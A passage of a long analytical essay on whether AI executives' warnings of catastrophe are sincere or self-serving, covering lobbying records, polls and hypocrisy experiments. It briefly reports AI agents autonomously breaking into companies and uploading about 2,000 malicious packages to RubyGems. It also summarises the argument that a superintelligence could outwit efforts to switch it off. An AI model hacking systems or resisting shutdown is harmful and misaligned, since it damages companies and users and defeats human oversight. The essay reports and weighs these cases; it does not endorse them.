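A different version of the advertising charge fits Anthropic better. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* reported in 2025 that Amodei had centred the company's brand on safety and transparency. A firm that sells itself as careful gains when customers think careless AI is dangerous, as a maker of burglar alarms gains from news of burglaries. Accused of overhyping, Amodei replied that some of his claims "just can be verified now", and that the rest would depend on the future. He is right that checking the claims is the way to settle the matter, but customers can't yet check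 a prediction about superintelligence.

The warnings probably help with hiring as well. Some of the best researchers fear AI, and a company that shares their fear has an advantage in recruiting them. *Obsolete* doubts that AI companies still need warnings of doom to attract engineers, and the high salaries are probably enough for most. But a warning could help to recruit someone like Leike, who moved to Anthropic after leaving OpenAI over safety. A false warning would be a risky way to recruit such people, since they would soon be working beside the person who gave it and might discover it was false.

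### Warnings as distraction

Many critics on the left don't care whether the warnings are sincere. Lennard says we could waste time guessing at what technology billionaires believe, when talk of extinction is plainly a convenient way to avoid discussing the known harms of AI. She notes that the September warnings came just as opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across the political spectrum. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* gives the much graver example of Lavender, a system that the Israeli army used, according to the journalist Yuval Abraham, to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. Nobody had lost control of Lavender, which in Abraham's account did what its users wanted. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* calls superintelligence an "accountability sink", because the more we discuss what AI might decide to do, the less we discuss what its makers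 are choosing to do.

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) contrasts AI companies with American cigarette companies, whose heads met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to answer evidence against smoking by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies do the reverse, obscuring evidence of present harm by talking about future harm. American and European policy documents from 2016 and 2021 discussed the risks of AI without mentioning the collapse of society. By September 2023, the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the extinction statement and praising voluntary rules in the same speech, and she later pushed to weaken the EU's AI Act. Kayser-Bril doesn't claim that the company heads planned this together. He thinks it more likely that they saw how well the story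 worked and kept telling it.

Amodei draws the opposite lesson from tobacco. Digi24 reports that he said the cigarette and opioid companies knew of dangers and didn't talk about them, and that AI companies could end up in the same position. Both men could be right, since a company can speak openly about one danger in order to say less about another.

If the warnings distract from present harms, we would expect attention to those harms to fall, or at least grow more slowly, as talk of extinction grows. We would also expect lawmakers to neglect bills about present harms, and companies to welcome rules for hypothetical systems while fighting rules for existing ones.

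In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) restated the charge as an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of extinction has four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that if it has these effects, it distracts from present harms. For each effect, they asked whether it exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone.

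On investment, they found that funding for generative AI had grown nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a better explanation than the warnings, because it had prompted both the investment and the worry. Executives have great influence on policy, but tobacco and energy executives usually used theirs to play risks down. Former OpenAI employees complained to the American securities regulator in 2024 that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from warning regulators about safety risks, which would be odd if it wanted to steer the discussion toward danger. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 while vetoing the one about catastrophic risk.

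Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the charge is "largely unsupported". They also rely on Grunewald's *Attention on existential risk from AI likely hasn't distracted from current harms from AI* (2023), which found that public interest in AI ethics had held steady or grown and that organisations working on it were still getting funding. They accept that there may be some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data may do nothing to prevent extinction, so someone with a limited budget would have to choose between the two.

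Their paper is useful mainly because it separates points that critics usually treat as one, but it doesn't prove that the warnings are harmless. It argues against most of the four effects with only one or two examples each. Even if attention to present harms grew, it might have grown faster without the talk of extinction, and search trends can't show whether it would have. Experiments that give some readers a warning and others none can test this more directly. Risto Uuk, a co-author, also works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 call for a pause.

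Events since then have given the distraction reading mixed support. The AI Act that became law in 2024 banned some present uses of AI and put extra duties on the most capable general models, so European lawmakers dealt with both. In late October 2026, weeks after the September warnings, Anthropic told investors that opposition to data centres was growing and becoming better organised, so if the warnings were meant to make people forget about data centres, they hadn't worked.

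The summer's attacks also make it harder to separate present harms from future ones, because an AI system that attacks a company today causes harm now and is also an early example of what the warnings describe. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, also from the left, lists further break-ins by OpenAI's agents. Researchers said the agents had uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems, a store of code used across the software industry, though OpenAI called their actions "benign".

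The best evidence that the warnings are a distraction is Altman's conduct in May 2023. Tech Policy Press' *Artificial intelligence and the ever receding horizon of the future* points out that he signed the extinction statement soon after suggesting that European rules on present concerns, such as privacy and copyright, might drive OpenAI out of Europe. He withdrew the threat within days, but he was still asking for attention to a distant danger while objecting to rules that would have applied to products he was already selling.

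### Warnings as lobbying

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. Accusing AI companies of seeking it contradicts the simplest form of the distraction charge, since a company can't use the same warning both to fend off a law and to get it passed. A critic can make both accusations only by saying that the companies want rules about future dangers instead of rules about present ones.

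The economist George Stigler argued that established companies often want regulation because it keeps competitors out. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) gives the example of the American airline licensing board, which never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. The American Conservative's *Give Us a Monopoly or Everyone Dies!* cites Philip Morris, which had half the American cigarette market when it lobbied for a law banning the kinds of marketing a newcomer would need.

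A safety audit costs a large company about as much as a small one. If an audit cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, it would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue, which is about $68 billion a year at the pace of its third quarter in 2026. It would take 40% of the revenue of a start-up that brings in $50 million a year. Liability is different because a company with more customers can expect more lawsuits. Townhall notes that Amodei's September essay asks for audits and doesn't mention product liability.

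The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* also questions the auditors. It says that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties are a good reason for a government to choose the auditors itself. They are weaker evidence of a plot, because people who fear AI have few places to work or donate, so we should expect personal ties among them.

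If a company is seeking regulatory capture, we should expect it to back rules that small rivals can't afford to follow and oppose rules that would cost it a lot. If it wants the rules because it fears AI, it should accept exemptions for small companies and support laws that bind it, even when its largest rivals object. We can compare these predictions with what companies did on several actual bills.

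| Measure | What it would do | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | Require safety plans for models costing over $100 million to train, and let the state sue over catastrophes | Asked for changes, then said the benefits "likely" outweighed the costs | Opposed it |
| Federal ban on state AI rules (2025, failed) | Stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years | Opposed it | Had asked for relief from state laws |
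| California's SB 53 (2025, law) | Make large developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents | Endorsed it | Asked the state to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025, law) | Much the same as SB 53, after amendments | Welcomed it at signing | Welcomed it at signing |

Google and Meta also opposed SB 1047, according to Obsolete, while Musk supported it. So three of the largest developers fought the first serious attempt to impose binding rules on them, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry as a whole was using fear to get itself regulated.

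Anthropic's record is closer to that of a company that wants to be regulated, though lightly. In 2024 it asked California to drop a proposed new agency and to limit the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. A company hoping to capture a regulator would presumably have supported creating the agency. But these requests also made the bill less burdensome for Anthropic, and its final letter to Newsom did not fully endorse the bill.

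SB 53 is harder to explain as an attack on start-ups, because its main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The "three guys in a garage" whom Townhall worries about would pay nothing. Size would still be an advantage among the companies those duties cover. With the invented $20 million audit, a company just over the threshold would pay 4% of its revenue, more than a hundred times Anthropic's share.

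California's SB 813 would be a better test. As introduced in 2025, it would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI models and given certified developers some protection against lawsuits. A large company could easily pay for certification and would have the most lawsuits to avoid. A company that lobbied for SB 813 would look much more like Philip Morris than one that endorsed SB 53, so a journalist could ask each company what it told legislators about SB 813.

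Amodei has also asked for much the same thing for years. He recommended a "testing and auditing regime" to the Senate in 2023, when Anthropic was a small challenger and OpenAI and Google had more to gain from rules that favoured large companies. Altman has been less consistent. He asked senators for a licensing agency in 2023, OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, and in 2025 he told the Senate that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous. In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules and endorsed four pending California bills, according to Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About*, a strongly partisan source.

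Anthropic now wants more than disclosure. Zeteo's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* describes a bill Anthropic drafted that would let the government block a model that might kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Zeteo takes this as permission to kill up to 50. The numbers match the definition of catastrophic risk in SB 53. A threshold for blocking a model doesn't excuse smaller harms as long as the bill leaves ordinary liability law alone, which lawmakers should check.

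In November Amodei went further. His proposals included letting the government stop a company from training a model or using it internally, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile account. That power would apply to Anthropic as much as to any other company. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported on 1 December that his proposals had met with a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, so he may never have to comply with them.

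The capture reading is most convincing for open models, which anyone can download and run. Their makers can't recall a model if someone finds a danger after release, so a strict approval rule could shut them out. Meta can afford audits, but it might not be able to prove that a model is safe in the hands of everyone who downloads it. Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, would benefit. But someone who sincerely fears misuse would also worry more about models that can't be recalled, so Anthropic's position on open models is weak evidence of its motives. Wilcox (2026), in *Claude’s cultish creators see AI doom — and a big opening in DC*, counts Anthropic's support for limits on chip sales to China against it, but that support is ambiguous in the same way. The limits hold back Anthropic's competitors, and Amodei would also want them if he believed what he says about authoritarian governments.

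AI companies and their leaders fund opposing sides in politics. In 2025 Andreessen's venture firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped to launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million. It campaigned against Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, when he ran for Congress. Meta started its own fund in California that year to support candidates friendly to AI. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic's donation fits either regulatory capture or sincere fear. The spending on the other side fits neither explanation and looks like ordinary opposition to regulation by companies.

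Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes a simpler test from Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser. He told Amodei and Altman that they were the frontier, so they could slow down without a law. Anthropic has since delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment, according to Amodei, whom Hot Air quotes. The delay is short, and outsiders can't easily tell how much of it Anthropic would have needed anyway, but it is the kind of voluntary slowdown Sacks asked for.

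### Self-serving, sincere and true

A dentist who says that a patient needs a filling will earn money from the filling. He may also believe what he says, and the tooth may be decayed. We would look at his prices to learn what he gains, at how he treats his own family to learn what he believes, and at an X-ray to learn whether the tooth is decayed. High prices are not evidence about the tooth, only a reason to show the X-ray to another dentist.

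Many of the critics accept that the warnings may be sincere. Townhall allows that the companies' fears "may be sincere", and The American Conservative says that Amodei "may indeed have some benevolent intentions". Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, thinks the industry has promoted a myth about its own genius so successfully that it now seems to believe it. That kind of sincerity would not be reassuring, because people who profit from a belief have less reason to question it.

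Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the dangers worse. But he thinks Amodei's moral concerns and self-interest can't be aligned, and he observes that Amodei wasn't concerned enough to delay selling shares. Bank examiners can change what a bank does because the government can punish the bank, but Amodei's voluntary evaluators have no such force behind them. On this view, we should take the warning seriously and let someone else write the rules.

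Whether the warning is true depends on arguments about AI, which people can dispute without knowing anything about Amodei's finances. Swoboda and colleagues also examine two arguments against worrying much about superintelligence. The first is that AI could end humanity only with the help of human carelessness or malice, so guarding against those would be enough. They reply that guarding against carelessness may itself require studying how a disaster could happen. The second is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI, by not building it, keeping it away from weapons, or switching it off. They think people have a much better chance of stopping a superintelligence before anyone builds it than afterwards, when it might outwit anyone trying to switch it off.

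A rule can also be worth having even if the company that asked for it profits. The tobacco law that Philip Morris wanted may have protected Marlboro from new competitors, but it gave American health officials the power to regulate cigarettes for the first time. A legislator who receives a draft bill from Anthropic could keep the parts that would make AI safer, remove any protection from lawsuits, and have the government choose the auditors.

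## Reading the polls on AI leaders' warnings

Many Americans seem to take warnings like Amodei's seriously without wanting leaders like him in charge of the technology. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll of 1,202 adults taken between 24 and 27 September, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

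Since 73 and 74 add up to 147, at least 47% of adults must hold both views, and as many as 73% could. Quinnipiac could get the exact figure by counting the people who gave both answers, and a journalist could ask for it.

Even the exact figure wouldn't show that anyone believed the leaders. A woman may fear AI because a fraudster used it to imitate her son's voice, without knowing who Amodei is. Polls can show how many people think AI is dangerous and how many trust the people who make it, but they rarely show whether the makers' warnings contributed to that fear.

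### How many people fear extinction

Poll results depend heavily on the question asked. Public First, a London research firm, polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, days after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% said AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją* reports that 15% saw a very small risk and 7% none.

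Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* quotes Politico's own summary, that 63% "say AI could destroy humanity one day". That figure combines the top three answers. Read literally, it should be 78%, because people who see a very small risk also think AI could destroy humanity. A writer could get a calmer headline from the 37% who saw at least a significant risk, or the 17% who were almost certain. Interia's summary says 63% see a "serious" threat, but 26 of those 63 points came from people who called the risk moderate.

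In an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 33% of respondents saw a "high risk" of human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The table lists these results alongside older ones from YouGov, MarketingProfs, Reason and Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023).

| Poll | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos, May 2023, 4,415 adults | AI could threaten the future of civilisation | 61% |
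| YouGov, July 2023, 1,001 voters | AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race | About 75% |
| YouGov, Nov–Dec 2024, 1,110 adults | Concerned that AI will end the human race | 36% |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% |
| Politico/Public First, Sept 2026, 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Quinnipiac, Sept 2026, 1,202 adults | Concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
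| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos, Oct 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 33% |

Differences in the polls' wording explain the last column much better than changes in public opinion do. If the column tracked opinion, fear would have halved by 2024, almost doubled in September 2026 and then halved again within weeks. When pollsters asked whether AI "could" threaten humanity, between 61% and 75% agreed or were concerned. When they asked about something that "will" happen, or about a "high" risk, the share was between 33% and 41%.

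People can also be concerned about something without expecting it. A homeowner may buy fire insurance without expecting her house to burn down. The 73% in Quinnipiac's poll could all be concerned about extinction and still put the chance of it at 1%. To learn what people expect, a pollster has to ask about likelihood, as YouGov did in an October 2025 survey for Yahoo that Android Central described.

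Asking about a fear can also create it. Someone who has never thought about human survival has to think about it when an interviewer asks whether AI threatens it, and "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer to give. The ABC poll partly avoided this problem by listing several dangers. Far more people saw a high risk of hacking (73%), job losses (65%) or people losing the ability to make their own decisions (62%) than of extinction. In May 2026, the consultancy Veleonis and the polling firm co/efficient asked registered voters to describe how AI could help or harm them. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports two harms from their answers, job loss (mentioned by 34%) and misinformation (32%).

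### What moved in September

Measuring a change in opinion requires polls that asked the same question before and after. In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of respondents who said AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in the four days to 20 September, the highest since the series began in March, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The September poll had 1,277 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points. If August's poll had about the same margin, the margin for the difference is about 4 points (the square root of 3² + 3²), so the rise could be chance.

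Quinnipiac's equivalent figure fell slightly instead. The share who said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives was 55% in March and 53% in September. It had been 44% in April 2025, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*, so the 11-point rise came before OpenAI's agents had attacked anyone and before Coxon had resigned.

This stability is a little surprising, since 69% of those who answered the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed the news of the companies' calls for a slowdown. But neither question was about extinction. A person could have become more afraid for humanity in September without changing her mind about how AI affects her own daily life. There appears to be no poll that asked the same question about extinction shortly before and shortly after the September warnings.

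*The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) presented the Politico poll as showing that most Americans were being persuaded by the AI leaders' claims. A single poll can't show that, because it doesn't measure what the same people thought a week earlier. "Terrified" is also a strong word for the 26% who chose "moderate".

The Annenberg Public Policy Center uses a better design. It interviewed 1,320 American adults in June and July 2026, including 1,241 it had already interviewed in February and March. Asking the same people again shows how many changed their minds in each direction. Polls that use separate samples can't show this. If a tenth of the public grew more afraid and another tenth grew less afraid, two such polls would show no change.

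Surveying the same people again after September would still not isolate the effect of Amodei's essay, because between July and late September Americans also heard about the Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation, Trump calling the alarm a hoax, and local fights over data centres before the midterm elections. To separate these causes, researchers would have to randomly assign people to hear different warnings.

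### Slower or stopped

The poll results are more consistent on what people want done, once we consider the answer choices offered. Reuters/Ipsos found that 55% thought slowing AI development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or didn't answer. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of respondents in a late September Associated Press-NORC poll said AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, based on a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September.

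In Politico's poll, 48% were for a pause and 31% for carrying on. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% chose to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, while 47% chose to slow down. The public seems tougher in Politico's poll, but some of its 48% would probably have preferred a slowdown if the poll had offered one. IRTAFAX's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* describes the pause option as the view that AI is already advanced enough, which a person who is happy with today's chatbots and not frightened of AI could agree with.

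A poll's sponsor can word a question to make a pause sound more attractive. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. That condition is hard to reject, and the question would have been a tougher test of support if it had mentioned that a pause might also slow medical research. Other pollsters also find majorities who want more caution, so the result has some value, but it shouldn't count as proof that two-thirds would vote for a moratorium.

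The same problem affects questions about racing other countries. When Reuters/Ipsos asked which was more important, 73% chose developing AI safely and responsibly and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. But nearly half of Trump's 2024 voters told Public First that the United States shouldn't give way to other countries on AI even if staying ahead meant taking risks. Many of them might also choose "safely and responsibly" if a pollster offered that option.

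Comparing polls across years needs the same care. In July 2023, 72% of voters preferred slowing AI down, and in 2026, 55% said slowing it would be good. These figures don't show whether support rose or fell, because the 2023 poll asked people whether they would slow AI down or speed it up, while the later one asked whether slowing it would be good or bad. Support for caution was already widespread in 2023 and remained so after the September warnings. In late October, for example, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI.

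### What people mean when they say they don't trust AI leaders

People who distrust a company head may think he is insincere, reckless or greedy, and most polls don't show which. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked on 13 November about the leaders of major AI companies as a group. Someone rating their trustworthiness "in general" couldn't say that Altman is honest about the danger but shouldn't be running OpenAI.

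*Young People Hate AI CEOs* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes a narrower question that CNBC and Generation Lab asked Americans aged 18 to 34 in August: "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?" Someone who fully believed Amodei's warning could answer that she doesn't trust him because he is building the thing he warns about. Low scores are therefore not evidence that people think the leaders are making the danger up, and a convincing warning might even lower the scores.

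Among the 1,088 young people in that survey, about 76% distrusted Amodei, according to Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names*. Wilkins reports that 71% distrusted Zuckerberg and 69% distrusted Altman. If warning the public earned a leader trust, we would expect fewer people to distrust Amodei than Zuckerberg, who doesn't warn of catastrophe. Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted of the nine executives, with 35% trusting him.

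But Veleonis found a different order in May among 1,566 registered voters of all ages. Amodei's net rating was −33, Altman's −51 and Zuckerberg's −66. The order may differ because young people have different opinions. The August survey also seems to have offered only "trust" and "don't trust" as answers, since Nadella's two figures add up to 100%. Young people who had never heard of Amodei may therefore have chosen "don't trust". I wouldn't conclude from either poll that warnings help or harm a leader's reputation.

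Distrust was already widespread before September. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%. The question covers any business that uses AI, so it doesn't directly measure trust in OpenAI or Anthropic.

Quinnipiac's earlier polls come closer. In April 2025, 5% of Americans believed that people and organisations who represent their interests were leading AI development, 37% didn't, and 54% said they didn't know enough (Quinnipiac University, 2025). By March 2026, 5% still believed it, but the share who didn't had grown to 47%. Most of the new sceptics seem to be people who previously said they didn't know enough.

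The public distrusts politicians on AI as well as AI leaders. In the Veleonis survey, 83% of voters distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly, and in the Associated Press poll, 67% of adults disapproved of Trump's handling of AI. However, Veleonis found that voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft positively, by 20 points on average, while Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI had negative ratings of between 20 and 42 points.

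### Why fear and distrust go together

People may believe the warnings without liking the people who give them. A company head who says his product might kill people is admitting something most sellers would hide, which makes him easier to believe. Some of the warnings also came from researchers such as Coxon, who had less to gain. If so, fear should have risen after 8 September, especially among people who followed the news. Ipsos could test this by comparing the 69% who had followed the slowdown story with everyone else, but it would have to allow for the likelihood that people who follow AI news were already more worried.

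The incidents of 2026 may have done more than any speech to raise fear of AI. If so, fear should have begun to rise in July, when the public learned that AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, and it should centre on AI systems acting by themselves. The 73% who see a high risk of hacking fit this explanation. However, when Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and only 33% chose autonomous AI agents. CBS News found that most Americans worry about AI acting on its own to harm people, which is consistent with the Quinnipiac result because a person can worry about both and still worry more about one.

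Another possible explanation is that most people already thought AI was dangerous, and the 2023 polls support this one best. About three in four voters said then that AI could eventually threaten the human race, close to the 73% of adults who told Quinnipiac in 2026 that they were concerned about human survival. The questions weren't identical, and the 2023 figure covers only voters, but the similarity makes it hard to argue that the September warnings created most of the fear.

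Even so, the 2023 polls came after public warnings about AI had begun. Musk and others had called for a pause that March, and Reason noted that the polls followed such calls. The beliefs people already held may have come partly from those earlier warnings.

Distrust may be a cause of the fear, which would make it unsurprising that high concern and low trust appear together. A passenger who thinks an airline skimps on maintenance will be more nervous about flying with it, and people who think AI leaders are careless or greedy likewise have a reason to expect AI to go wrong. The Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 73% worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm, which expresses both distrust and fear.

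Results from abroad make it less likely that purely American causes, such as Trump's "hoax" remark and the midterms, explain most of the concern about AI. Public First put the same questions to more than 2,000 people each in Britain, Germany, Spain, Canada and France. In these countries and the United States, 55% to 65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 45% to 51% wanted a pause, IRTAFAX reported. But 17% of Americans were almost certain that AI would destroy humanity, compared with an average of 12% across the six countries.

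British opinion of AI companies is poor too. TechRadar's *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* reported in October 2026 that 59% of British adults had an unfavourable view of them, compared with 52% for arms manufacturers. Among daily AI users, 41% had a favourable view and 34% an unfavourable one, while 76% of non-users had an unfavourable view. Using AI may make people like the companies more, or people who dislike the companies may avoid their products.

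All six countries in the Politico poll are rich and Western. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which draws on surveys from more than 30 countries, found that people in South-East Asia are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their governments to regulate it. American and European opinion on AI is therefore a poor guide to opinion in the rest of the world.

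### The missing question about motive

No poll has turned up with a question about why people think AI leaders give these warnings, or about the objection itself. One may exist, but the well-known polls of September and October don't seem to have included either question. Commentators who say the public sees through the warnings, or has fallen for them, are guessing.

A few surveys come close. In late May 2026 The Economist and YouGov (2026) showed Americans five statements about AI, adapted from Pope Leo XIV and from leading figures and critics in the industry, without saying who had made them. The most popular was the pope's claim that AI can't know what love, work, friendship or responsibility mean; 83% agreed with it. This measures what people think of a message when they don't know who said it. If YouGov had named the speaker to a random half of the sample, the difference between the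 halves would have shown how much the name raises or lowers agreement.

ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that nearly six in ten people in Britain agreed with Amodei's prediction that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within five years. This suggests that many people find one of his warnings plausible, but it doesn't show whether they think he gave it honestly. YouGov used an AI interviewer to ask Americans what they want AI companies to know, and corporate responsibility and trust was one of the themes in their answers. The participants had volunteered for the interview, so their answers don't show how common any view is.

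A pollster who wanted to fill the gap could start with two separate questions:

1. "Some heads of AI companies say that AI could cause a catastrophe. Do you think they believe this?"
2. "Do you think these warnings help their companies, for example by attracting investment or bringing in laws they want?"

Asking about sincere, commercial and political motives separately would be better than making people choose one, because a leader can have all three. People should also be able to answer "some do and some don't" or "not sure".

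Pollsters should ask about the objection separately: "If the head of an AI company believes that AI could cause a catastrophe, what should the company do?" The possible answers could be to stop regardless of what other companies do, to stop only if the others stop too, to carry on because a less careful company might take its place, or to carry on because the benefits are worth the risk. Pollsters should ask about the danger of AI first, so that thinking about motives doesn't affect people's answers about the danger.

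The most useful result would be how people who fear AI and distrust its leaders answer the question of whether those leaders believe their own warnings. If most say yes, their distrust is probably about recklessness or greed. If most say no, they must have their own reasons for being afraid.

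## Experiments on speakers who act against their own advice

Unlike polls, experiments can show whether a leader's conduct makes people doubt his warning. They do this by randomly assigning people to a speaker who follows his own advice or to one who doesn't.

Psychologists have found that people trust a speaker less when his conduct contradicts his message, and more when he argues against his own interest. The head of an AI company who warns about AI could face both effects. But most of the experiments concern climate scientists, solar panels and everyday misdeeds, so we have to judge how far their results apply to him.

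### Climate researchers with high energy bills

In 2016 Shahzeen Attari, David Krantz and Elke Weber surveyed about 3,000 Americans and found that respondents were more willing to take energy-saving advice from a climate researcher with a small carbon footprint, according to Indiana University's *IU research shows climate scientists are more credible* (2016). *Climate change communicators’ carbon footprints affect their audience’s policy support* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2019) reports a larger version with 3,646 people. Each participant read about a talk by a leading researcher who told his audience to fly less, save energy at home and use public transport, and who recommended one of six policies, such as a carbon tax. Someone then asked how much energy he used at home. Half the participants read that he had a modest home and a low bill, and the other half read that he had a large home,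 a high bill and no efficient appliances.

On a credibility scale from −1 to +1, the frugal researcher averaged 0.51 and the wasteful one 0.07. The gap had been slightly larger in 2016, at 0.55 against 0.00. Support for the policy he recommended differed much less, and was about 0.2 points lower on a five-point scale when he was wasteful. For renewable energy, the most popular of the six policies, the difference was only 0.07 points and could have been due to chance.

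The credibility score probably exaggerates how much trust the researcher lost. One of its six statements is that his behaviour is consistent with his advice, and anyone who had just read about his large house would disagree with that, however much they trusted his science. Moving from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree" on that statement alone would lower the score by 0.33, which is three quarters of the gap, though the actual effect was presumably smaller. Policy support is the better guide here in any case, because Amodei is asking the public to back a law, not to change their own behaviour.

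Among people who gave the researcher a very low credibility score, 26 out of 34 opposed the carbon tax, while 69 out of 81 who gave him a very high score supported it. This gap may overstate the effect of credibility, because people who dislike a carbon tax may find its advocate less credible for that reason. The team randomly assigned the energy bill, not the credibility, and the bill moved support by only about 0.2 points.

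In a separate experiment with 1,772 people, Attari and colleagues tested whether a researcher could regain credibility. Some participants read that he used to fly all over the world but now flew only twice a year, or not at all. Others read about similar changes at home. Participants found even the partly reformed researcher about as credible as one with a low footprint, so they seem to have judged him by his current behavior.

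Participants also minded his energy use at home more than his flying, although flying adds much more to a researcher's footprint, as Behavioral Scientist's *No One's Perfect* points out. Attari and colleagues suggest that many people may excuse flying as part of the job. They didn't test this explanation, but if it's right, people may also partly excuse an AI leader who argues that nobody can make frontier models safe without building them.

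### Why people dislike hypocrites

People can dislike a hypocrite and still believe what he says. Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017), in *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, argue that people dislike hypocrites for misleading others about their own conduct. When someone condemns a misdeed, people assume that he doesn't commit it, so a hypocrite gains a good reputation that he hasn't earned.

The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* summarises five studies of why people dislike hypocrites. In the first, 619 people read about misdeeds such as a student cheating on a take-home exam. They thought better of a character who condemned the cheating, but only if they knew nothing about that character's own behaviour. In the second, condemning a misdeed improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that".

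The third study compared hypocrites with liars. One character says it is wrong to download music illegally and then does it, while another says she doesn't do it and then does. The 451 participants rated hypocrites about 32 on average and liars 36, compared with 45 for people who did the same things without comment. In a later replication with 338 people, both hypocrites and liars again received lower ratings than the silent wrongdoers. The difference between hypocrites and liars almost disappeared, but the sample was too small to settle whether it exists.

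The fourth study is the most relevant to AI. It included "honest hypocrites", who condemn a misdeed but admit that they sometimes commit it. Participants judged them no more harshly than people who committed the same misdeed and said nothing about it. In the fifth study, admitting to an unrelated but equally serious misdeed did not bring the same leniency.

Amodei and Altman are somewhat like the honest hypocrites, because their warnings about AI don't mislead anyone into thinking they have stopped building it. If Jordan and colleagues are right, people who disapprove of building AI should think no worse of Amodei than of a company head who builds it without warning anyone, though they may still think badly of both.

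But an honest hypocrite admits to a lapse, and Amodei doesn't think building AI is a lapse. He says it is the right thing to do in the circumstances. Audiences may like that less. Huppert and colleagues, writing for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, report that admitting to a nuanced view can damage a speaker's standing more than hypocrisy does. In their research on honesty, someone who takes the realistic view that lying is sometimes acceptable can be judged more harshly than someone who condemns all lying and then lies. "AI may kill us, and I should build it" is also a nuanced view, so a leader could lose goodwill by being open about it.

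The theory of Jordan and colleagues also suggests that people will be angriest when a company gains a reputation by presenting itself as the careful one and then turns out to be careless, because those who relied on that reputation will feel cheated. People are more likely to feel cheated by Anthropic because it dropped its 2023 pledge to pause than because it builds AI, which it never hid. The fifth study suggests that being open about building AI wouldn't earn it forgiveness for breaking a promise about safety.

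### Solar panels and private beliefs

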